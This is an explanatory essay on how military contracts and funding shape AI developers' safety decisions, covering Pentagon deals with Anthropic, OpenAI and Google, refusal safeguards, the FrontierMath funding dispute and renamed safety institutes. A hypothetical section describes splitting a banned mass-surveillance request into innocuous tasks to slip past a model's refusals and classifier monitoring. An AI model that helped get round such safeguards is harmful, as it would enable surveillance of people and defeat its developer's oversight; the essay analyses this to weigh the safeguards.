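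A developer can ask what happened in an operation, but the military may hold the question against it. Someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about Claude's part in the Maduro raid. In the memorandum justifying the supply-chain risk designation, Emil Michael counted the company's questions about an operation as a sign of hostility, even though Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

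One advantage of relying on existing law is that officials already have to obey it and may face penalties if they don't. Government lawyers decide what the law permits, and courts, inspectors and congressional committees can check those decisions if they have clearance and learn of the use. The developer has no special role, although OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a violation. Relying on the law also requires people inside the Pentagon to have the time and authority to object. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk of civilian harm.

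Refusals are the easiest of the four to check without seeing any secret prompts. The developer, the Pentagon and its cloud providers can all test the model before delivery. Since a deployed Claude model stays fixed, a refusal that works at delivery should still work a year later. The public can't run these tests because it has no access to the military versions.

But a model has only the information its user provides, and it can't verify who is asking or why. Forbidden work can also look like permitted work, since tracking a foreign agent takes roughly the same analysis as tracking an American. Anthropic made Claude Gov less likely to refuse so it could handle classified documents and military planning. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also built its two limits into Claude as safeguards. These may stop some requests, but the court's finding suggests that Anthropic couldn't rely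 on them to enforce its policy in the military version.

OpenAI relies mainly on controlling deployment. It offers its models only through the cloud and runs its own "safety stack", including programs (classifiers) that scan for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would also be involved. The company says these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If that is accurate, OpenAI can watch for misuse as it happens, which Anthropic could not do. However, its cleared staff could not freely tell the public what they saw. Nobody outside can confirm how much they see, because the government blacked out the contract's entire oversight section. In a leaked internal post, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He runs a competitor, and he later apologised for the post's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views,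 so the remark is weak evidence either way.

The restriction to the cloud is partly technical. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) points out that today's frontier models need a cloud connection anyway. OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because that would require running them on the weapon itself. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link. But a drone that keeps its link could receive targets from a model in the cloud with no person in between, and only the contract, the classifiers and the staff could prevent this.

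The Pentagon said it feared this kind of control from Anthropic, which defended itself by showing that it had no such power. OpenAI reassures the public by claiming a similar power, saying it can update its classifiers and keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. A classifier that can block a forbidden request can also block a legitimate one by mistake. The redactions make it impossible to tell whether the Pentagon accepted a kind of control from OpenAI that it would not have accepted from Anthropic, or whether OpenAI's control is narrower than its public account suggests.

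### An order to profile a city's residents

Suppose an officer in a Pentagon security office has bought a year of phone location records for an American city. The records contain device numbers instead of names. The officer wants the model to work out where each phone's owner sleeps, works and worships, match the phones to named people, and write a profile of every resident.

Anthropic's contract would forbid this as mass surveillance of Americans. But if the model complied, no one at Anthropic would see the request. The ban would work only if the officer or a colleague knew about it and cared enough to stop or report the project. If the company found out later, it could complain or end the contract.

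Under the clauses that OpenAI agreed to on 27 February, a department lawyer would ask whether any existing law prohibits the project. Buying the records is legal. The bar on "unconstrained monitoring" might not stop the project, because the lawyer could argue that work limited to one city and one stated purpose is constrained. If the office treats the work as intelligence, it needs a defined foreign intelligence purpose. That requirement should rule out a general search of the records, though perhaps not a search for foreign agents.

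The amendment of 2 March changes the answer because it names purchased data and prohibits deliberate tracking. The officer could argue that device numbers are not "identifiable information", but that is a poor argument for a project whose purpose is to identify people, and an honest lawyer should say no. However, the lawyer works for the department and may be the only person who considers the question.

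A model trained to refuse might well decline the request if the officer made it all at once. The officer could instead ask for a program that finds where each device spends the night, and then another that matches coordinates to street addresses. Both are ordinary data analysis, and the officer could run the programs without the model. This needn't involve trickery, because people usually break large projects into small tasks.

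OpenAI's monitoring has the best chance of catching the project while it is under way. A classifier that analyzed the whole series of requests might detect the pattern and alert a cleared researcher, who could block the work or raise it with the department. It would detect nothing once the programs were running on other government computers. If the department replied that this was lawful counterintelligence, the researcher could cite the amended contract, which is a much better basis for an objection than a general reference to the law. As a last resort, OpenAI, like Anthropic, could end the contract.

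### The document that asked for "minimal refusal rates"

How far OpenAI kept its refusals is disputed because of a contract document that The Intercept obtained in its lawsuit for government records. The document, a version of OpenAI's agreement labelled P00003, requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

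The Intercept had asked for final, signed contracts only, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the document was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full account of the mistake and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no firm date.

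OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the language. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the department proposed it in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it. The 27 February version has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

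The request is well documented, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed the wording. The evidence that OpenAI accepted it is much weaker, consisting of the signed paper of 6 February and a statement that a government lawyer made and withdrew within hours. Either side could easily support the denials by releasing the final text of one paragraph, but neither has done so.

Even the disputed wording would not prove that OpenAI had given up its red lines. A model for military analysts has to discuss weapons and attacks, which consumer chatbots often refuse to do, and Anthropic openly lowered refusals in Claude Gov for this reason. OpenAI could in principle supply a model that rarely refuses and use its classifiers to block the few forbidden uses. On 28 February, however, the company said publicly that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national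 security work, and criticised other laboratories for reducing theirs. If it had signed the clause three weeks earlier, those statements would be hard to reconcile with it.

### What Anthropic knew about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that runs Claude alongside other AI tools. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that the platform helps staff find "points of interest" and make decisions faster. Asked in June whether Claude had played a part in the strike, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models.

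There is no public evidence that Claude caused the mistake. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. The school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The journalist Karen Hao said on Science Friday that US officials considered it unlikely that AI was to blame. Those officials work for the government under investigation, but critics who blame Claude have so far only speculated.

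Amodei also said that the strike had not violated Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he can't know this if he doesn't know how the military used the model. He may have been relying on Maven's normal procedure, in which a person approves each strike. That would be a reasonable guess, but it wouldn't verify what happened in Minab. Even if Claude suggested the school as a target, the strike would have complied with Anthropic's policy as long as a person approved it.

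The policy also doesn't specify how carefully the person must check a target. Central Command reported hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Since many officers can review targets at the same time, this average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of military AI, warns that at high speed human approval could become a "rubber stamp". AI ought to give officers more time to think, but Shanahan, who supports military AI, fears they will use that time to make more decisions instead of better ones.

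To find out whether a person made a real decision, an investigator would need to know what Claude produced, what the officer saw and how long the officer had. Anthropic has none of this information. Claude Gov's monitor records risk scores for prompts, and Maven may keep fuller records, but the government and its contractors would hold all of these. The Pentagon is investigating the strike itself.

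## The case against military money in AI research

Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines apply to finished models. Some critics think military money has its main effect much earlier, when researchers choose what to study and learn what counts as a good result. On this view, the money can affect safety decisions even if no official asks for a change.

The reasoning runs in three steps:

1. Money selects problems. Researchers work on what someone will pay for.
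2. Selection forms norms. When many people spend years on the same problems, they come to share habits about which questions matter and how to score an answer.
3. Norms shape judgements of safety. Researchers use those habits to decide whether a system is reliable enough and which failures deserve attention.

If all three steps of the argument hold, a laboratory's staff could make a decision that suits the military without feeling any pressure, because they already see the problem as the military does. This makes the argument hard to test, since no contract would contain an order to make that decision.

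### What the Pentagon asks universities to study

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined grant solicitations, the documents in which an agency invites researchers to apply for money. They downloaded 46,175 from a public US government database, kept the 9,292 that came from the Defense Department, and dropped everything that was not a PDF. That left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

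The researchers used three tools to decide what to read closely. A search engine found documents by keyword, date and agency. A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, which revealed programmes that the department reissues regularly. A topic model, which sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together, divided the text into 40 themes. The researchers then concentrated on three recurring basic research programmes and a selection from 101 DARPA search results for "AI".

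The official definition of basic research is work with no specific application in mind, and some academics will accept military money for it but not for weapons. Widder and colleagues think the label can hide military aims. The 2024 call for one faculty fellowship quotes the official definition, then adds that the work must be "related to long-term national security needs". In a call to historically Black colleges, the Army Research Office suggested that research on laser sensing could help target artillery. Anyone who wants such a grant has a reason to consider military uses while planning the project. The label also lets researchers regard their work as unconnected to war, which Widder and colleagues call "moral wiggle room".

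The paper's main idea is "mutual enlistment", in which the department draws academics into its problems, and the methods academics are excited about change how the department describes those problems. In 2013, for example, officials revising a social science call replaced "belief formation" with "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm used in models popular at the time.

The exchange continues because officials repeatedly praise a method, then mention what the paper calls "one small problem" that more research should fix. In 2021, for example, they wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, had succeeded dramatically at chess and Go but might not work on practical problems.

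Military funders were at first sceptical of deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models. In solicitations from 2017 and 2018, they criticised its "crippling fragility", and in several they ruled out proposals that used it. By 2021 officials were predicting that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. They cited no evidence for this, and acknowledged in the same document that deep learning offers few guarantees about behaviour.

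This history fits "mutual enlistment" better than it fits the simple claim that funding determines which problems researchers study. New techniques tended to appear in Pentagon solicitations shortly after they became prominent in academic work, so the Pentagon was often following researchers. In 2018 it was also probably more worried about unreliable AI than many of the people it funded were.

The study can't show how much military money changed anyone's research. A solicitation describes what an agency hopes to fund, and the authors did not trace which projects won grants or what the winners did. They call their analysis indicative and did not try to measure how common each pattern was. They also did not compare these solicitations with those of civilian agencies, which might also ask applicants to explain how their work will be useful. They openly oppose American militarism, and one of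 them, Sireesh Gururaja, discloses that military funding partly supports his work.

Researchers can also have a great deal of freedom even when their funding paperwork uses military language. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum on applying to DARPA in the 1970s. Researchers had to explain the military value of their work, although what they knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". DARPA's staff found the attempts so poor that they wrote the justifications themselves, which the researchers never saw. Someone reading only those files would have greatly overestimated how much the scientists were thinking about war.

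Universities can depend heavily on military money. Widder and colleagues report that basic and applied research together make up less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development spending, yet the Pentagon supplies 42% of research funding at Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre for AI. Ending this funding would hurt the university far more than the Pentagon.

### How DARPA changed language research

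The best evidence that funding can form norms comes from natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Widder and colleagues claim that defence funding changed this field, citing *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023.

Senior academics remembered an early period of "patient money", when DARPA required no deliverables. Researchers presented small demonstrations, and a result was good if no machine had produced it before. Later the field organised itself around benchmarks, which are shared tests with fixed data and a scoring rule. One interviewee credited much of the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted measured results every year. Some interviewees complained that ideas lost funding if they did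 not score well at once, and the paper cites the decline of neural networks until 2011 as a notable case. If that is right, the demand for quick results helped delay the technology that every frontier laboratory now depends on.

The interviews are weaker evidence on DARPA's role than the citation suggests. The phrase "patient money" and the description of Tether's yearly metrics both come from participant 21. Other participants attributed the change to new statistical methods, or to a community that had grown too large to judge work by reputation. The researchers also counted citations and terms in published papers. These counts confirm that the field changed, but not why. Since Gururaja and Widder worked on both papers, the later one doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

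Other histories support a large role for DARPA, though they date it to the 1980s. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced the new tests of progress. From 1963 DARPA had given a few elite groups millions of dollars with few conditions. When the promised machines did not appear, it moved its money to narrow tasks of military and commercial interest, such as translation, where anyone could measure progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and resources to make this the norm in AI research. But *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives IBM's Fred Jelinek a leading part alongside DARPA's Charles Wayne, so a company helped to create the norm too.

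The link to safety is more speculative. According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarks rewarded accuracy and pushed aside other values, including the ability to explain a system's answers. A researcher trained this way might ask how often a model is right before asking why it is sometimes wrong or how it behaves outside the test. The habit has lasted. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should put ideas before scores, still describes benchmark results as fragile and often dependent on the choice of test.

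But none of these works examines a safety decision at a laboratory, and whether sponsors measurably change findings is a separate question. Benchmarks can also help safety, since a shared test can expose a weakness that a developer would rather ignore. Koch and Peterson find that big technology firms began to replace government as the main outside influence on AI research after 2012. If funders shape how people at frontier laboratories think about safety, investors and commercial customers have probably had more influence than the Pentagon.

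### Limits on publication and travel

Military interest can also restrict what researchers may publish and whom they may work with. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small. A government that sees an academic advance as a potential weapon has a reason to keep it from rivals. The paper warns of publication blackouts, travel restrictions on AI researchers, and university laboratories operating under classification rules. Officials who don't know how much a technique matters may restrict it as a precaution.

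Such limits would make safety research worse, because outsiders could not check results and researchers abroad might not hear about a failure that also affects their own systems. Much of this is still a forecast. Export controls already cover some AI hardware, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect controls on software and algorithms to follow. Some universities have rules against secrecy. Carnegie Mellon requires by default that researchers can publish military-funded work, although it makes exceptions and lets some semi-autonomous units do restricted research.

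Refusing military money would protect a university only from the conditions attached to that money. A government can still restrict a discovery because of its military value, no matter who funded the research.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a drone-footage programme that the Pentagon used in choosing targets, and several resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recounts that Google's leadership resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

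Google then published AI principles that promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In a separate pledge the same year, DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean promised not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the newsletter version of an essay by Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist.

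In February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance promise from its public website. Turner says that Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, and finds this hard to reconcile with Hassabis's claim that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google's Pentagon award came five months later, so it can't have caused the removal. The hope of winning such contracts might have caused it, but that is an inference from timing. Google could also have been responding to competitors or to a changed view of national security.

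Turner tried to stop Google from signing from inside the company. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how he collected about 250 signatures in February 2026 for a petition asking Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to use his influence. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he says experts in military and surveillance law praised. Hassabis referred him to senior policy staff, who did nothing with the proposal before Google signed.

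By late April the opposition was much larger. More than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* also reports their practical objection that Google can't monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the military to respect any limits.

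Google still signed an agreement, which states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google must also remove technical safeguards if they block lawful government action. That clause directly affects refusals and is much stronger evidence of military influence on safety than anything in the history of benchmarks. However, the argument from norms describes silent influence, and this is an explicit contract term.

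Several people left Google, including a director in June, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She told Biddle (2026) that such technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

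Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned the same month, believes Google's oversight is too weak for military deployment and for the safe development of superintelligence, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report. A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews every public sector contract against its AI principles, gives staff safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation.

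Dean left in August, and Turner later credited him with honouring his 2018 pledge. But Turner also says no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon deal, and Nolan (2026) describes many other problems at the laboratory in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

### Why the 2026 protest failed at Google

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, thinks staff have lost bargaining power because layoffs have made them easier to replace and managers hope AI will replace some of them. After 2018 Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal because the company had never clearly announced it. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted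 similar terms.

Employees can also be afraid to speak. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she could never criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared for their careers. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that her challenge helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The change matters for safety because former employees may be among the few people willing to describe a laboratory's problems in public.

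Protest had more effect at OpenAI. Its February agreement with the Pentagon caused dissent among staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The surveillance clause became stronger within days. It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to employees and how much to customers, who could cancel their subscriptions immediately.

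Many Google employees objected in 2026 for much the same reasons as in 2018, while the company's leadership became more willing to accept the work. The two cases therefore don't show that military money changed what employees believe. Departures could still change the norm over time. If the strongest objectors leave and new recruits join knowing about the contracts, the staff will probably become more comfortable with them. No one has yet measured whether this is happening.

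### Three replies

Defenders of military funding can point out that it paid for a great deal of open civilian science. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran DARPA's early computing work, believed in funding "people, not projects", and the money supported much of the first generation of AI research. The stricter funding that followed also had wide benefits. *More than Marketing?* (2024) notes that DARPA's speech recognition tests let researchers measure progress quickly and made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. Koch and Peterson go further and argue that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers gave up control of their own agenda.

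This is a good argument against the view that military money must corrupt research. It also in a way confirms that funding determines which problems researchers study, since the benefits came from DARPA redirecting a whole field. Koch and Peterson also describe drawbacks, including a concentration on ever-larger models that people find hard to interpret. DARPA supplied both the long-term funding and the yearly metrics, which suggests that the conditions of a grant matter more than whether the funder is military.

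A different reply is that a military customer can demand more testing than a consumer can. Someone who pays for a chatbot has to accept the company's terms, while the Pentagon can write tests into a contract and reject a product that fails. It has sometimes used this power, as in its early refusal to consider deep learning. In a 2022 solicitation, DARPA described trust as key to adopting autonomous systems and asked for research to make them more dependable. If buyers insisted on such work, military money could raise standards in ways that also benefit civilian users.

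It is unclear whether they will insist. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom teaches at the US Army War College, write that no binding standards govern how militaries design, validate or deploy AI. The existing procedures mostly date from the era of conventional weapons and offer little guidance on problems such as a model that works in one climate and fails in another. Hegseth's January 2026 order to remove obstacles in testing also discourages them from insisting.

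The last reply is that researchers who avoid the military give up influence over how it uses AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues share many of the critics' worries but want AI researchers to engage with the military, because armed forces lack the expertise to write good rules for AI. If everyone with doubts stays away, the people who remain will decide what counts as adequate testing.

Turner's experience shows how little engagement can achieve. He stayed for months, used the proper channels and offered detailed contract terms, but Google signed the contract without them. He was trying to change a commercial decision that senior managers wanted to make, so his case doesn't show that engagement always fails. The military might be more receptive to a researcher advising on how to test a targeting system, because officers also want the system to work.

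Refusing military money has limits, whether or not another supplier steps in. Hickey argues that general-purpose models make it easy to convert civilian work to military use. A researcher who turns down a DARPA grant and improves a commercial model instead may still help the armed forces. Refusing the grant keeps the researcher free of the funder's conditions but gives them no say over who uses the result.

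## Whether funding changes safety decisions

A laboratory that does what its funder asked may have had its own reasons. Competition, a new technical finding or a change of management can lead to the same decision, and several of these tend to happen at once at a fast-growing company. For this reason, nobody outside Google can say whether it dropped its weapons pledge in the hope of getting Pentagon work.

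To show that funding changed a decision, someone has to work out what the laboratory would have done without the funder. Nobody can observe that directly, but some kinds of evidence help:

- Dated drafts and minutes. If the laboratory had settled on the decision before the funder asked for it, the request was not the cause.
- The details of the decision. Many things could make a laboratory relax its rules, but few besides a funder's request would make it relax exactly the rule that the funder objected to.
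- A comparison with similar laboratories that did not depend on the same funder.
- A change in the funding. If the laboratory reverses its decision when the money stops, the money probably mattered.
- Statements that go against the speaker's interest. A denial is weak evidence, because a company would issue one whether or not it was true.

Even good records can mislead readers about how much funding affects safety decisions. Funders often choose recipients who already agree with them, which makes funding look more influential than it is. Laboratories may also drop ideas they expect a funder to dislike. The records would then show no request from the funder, and its influence would be underestimated.

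### What the Pentagon contract is worth to a laboratory

The 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year if the Pentagon spent the full amount over two years. In December 2026, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal figure of about $50 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at the end of November. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, when it announced its $30 billion funding round. Its revenue has very probably grown since, but the February figure is the relevant one for its dispute with the Pentagon that month.

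| | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $50 billion | $14 billion |
| Contract ceiling per year, as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Time needed to earn the full $200 million | About 35 hours | About 5 days |
| Money committed at the time of award (about $2 million), per year, as a share of revenue | 0.002% | 0.007% |

The two companies count sales through partners differently, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction would make the contract a large part of either business. Income from it is therefore very unlikely to be the main source of any military influence on their safety decisions. Anthropic's behaviour fits this, since the company risked losing the contract to keep two limits on how the military could use Claude.

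Larger military sales in future could matter more. To make up 10% of OpenAI's present revenue, they would have to reach $5 billion a year. That is 50 times the annual value of the award and more than a quarter of the roughly $18 billion that the Pentagon committed in 2024 through all its agreements of this type. Such growth is possible in the long run, but a company would have to be very optimistic to change its safety rules now for that reason alone. The government can also threaten much more of a company's business than its own contracts, because other customers may avoid a supplier that it has designated a supply-chain risk.

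OpenAI depends far more on investors' money than on the Pentagon's. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Pentagon's full $200 million would cover less than two days of that loss. A company losing money this quickly has to keep its investors confident, so if funding affects its safety decisions, the pressure is more likely to come from investors than from the Pentagon.

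### The Alan Turing Institute's turn to defence

An institute that depends on public money is in a much weaker position. The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for AI and data science. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reports that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body, agreed in 2024 to give the institute £100 million over five years. The institute doesn't release frontier models, so the decisions at stake were about what to study. Its subjects had included health, the environment and national security, and more recently responsible AI and ethics.

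In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chairman, Doug Gurr, and asked him to put defence and national security first. BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that Kyle made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" and suggested changing the leadership team. He acknowledged that the institute was independent. But he argued that "its current reliance on public funding" made value for money imperative, according to Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that he also wrote that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented".

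Kyle applied direct pressure by making a written demand and attaching a condition to the money. BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported Gurr's answer that the institute would "step up at a time of national need" but that defence should not be its "sole focus". Staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* reported that the institute's leaders promised to continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's missions and the interests of "our philanthropic and private funders". Having other funders gave them a reason to keep some of the work that Kyle wanted to redirect.

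It is less clear how much of the upheaval Kyle caused, because the institute was already in trouble. A UKRI review in 2024 called for changes to its governance, and at the end of that year 93 employees signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders. In March 2025 the chief executive, Jean Innes, said she wanted to focus on a small number of problems. In April, three months before Kyle's letter, the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would continue only 22 of its 104 projects.

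That plan meant dropping 82 projects. Computer Weekly reported that by the autumn the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78. The two counts may not cover exactly the same projects, but they are close, so the institute would probably have shrunk by about as much without the letter.

The government's influence on the direction of the change is much easier to trace. After the letter, the board commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how the institute could support the government's defence and intelligence aims. It also announced a new mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. Comparing the 22 projects chosen in April with those that remained after the autumn would better show how far Kyle's demand changed the research itself.

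The government stood by Kyle's demand after he changed posts. Innes resigned in September 2025, and Kyle was moved in a reshuffle the same month, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). On 18 September the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the government was still working to deliver Kyle's vision, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

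In 2026 a review for UKRI found clear evidence of scientific excellence at the Alan Turing Institute but unsatisfactory strategic alignment and value for money. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* lists the recommendations, which include a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". The review also recommended bringing back external scientific advice and scrutiny, which could give researchers some protection from political demands. A new chief executive, George Williamson, was due to start in May and produce a plan by September. At the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress".

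### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A funder can also influence what researchers disclose without asking them to change their research. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, created to measure AI progress. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. The public learned of the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI presented its o3 model. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored below 2%.

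Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of OpenAI's sponsorship. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch would keep back as a "holdout set". Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 presentation.

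In a post on the online forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote in a reply that Epoch had been "contractually limited" in what it could say. Epoch later added that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true, since "an AI company" doesn't identify OpenAI, but the second means that Epoch was partly responsible for what contributors weren't told.

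The evidence that OpenAI's money delayed disclosure is strong, because Epoch itself described the clause and had little to gain from doing so. OpenAI's motive is less certain. It may simply have wanted to keep an unannounced product secret.

There is much less evidence that the funding distorted the score. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, and an outsider can't check a verbal promise. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Besiroglu pointed to the holdout set as an independent check, but Epoch later described the set as still unfinished, so it could not have confirmed the score when OpenAI announced it.

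When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting tools or a different selection of problems. These explanations don't require any misuse of the solutions, but they show why readers of the first score needed to know who had paid for the test and who had run it.

FrontierMath measures mathematical skill, so a late disclosure about it endangered nobody. The same arrangement would be more serious for a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. A developer that owned the questions and controlled what the tester could reveal would have considerable influence over how the public judged the danger. Epoch has since promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell contributors about them before they take part.

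### The renamed safety institutes

Governments can change what counts as safety when they own the body that studies it. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes after a summit in 2023, and both renamed them in 2025. In February Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the UK's institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to study demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

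Ministers announced the changes themselves, so the government's role is not in doubt. They were entitled to make them, because the institutes are government offices and an elected government may decide what its own staff work on. But people outside government rely on the institutes as neutral judges of AI risk. If an institute stops examining a problem, they could take the lack of bad results as evidence that the problem has gone away.

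A new name doesn't prove that the testing got worse. CAISI still tests models before their release. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, which suggests it had not given up on safety. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) still uses the new name in September 2026, after a change of prime minister. A fair test of the change would compare what each institute tested, and which weaknesses it published, before and after 2025. Testing is most likely to have declined on the subjects that ministers named, such as bias.

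### Anthropic's scaling policy and the Pentagon's ultimatum

Sometimes the only evidence of pressure is that two things happened at about the same time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Starting in September 2023, the policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

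Anthropic changed its safety pledge while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its limits on military use. Either the same day or the day before, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until Friday to lift those limits. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* said the two stories together "arguably paint a chilling picture".

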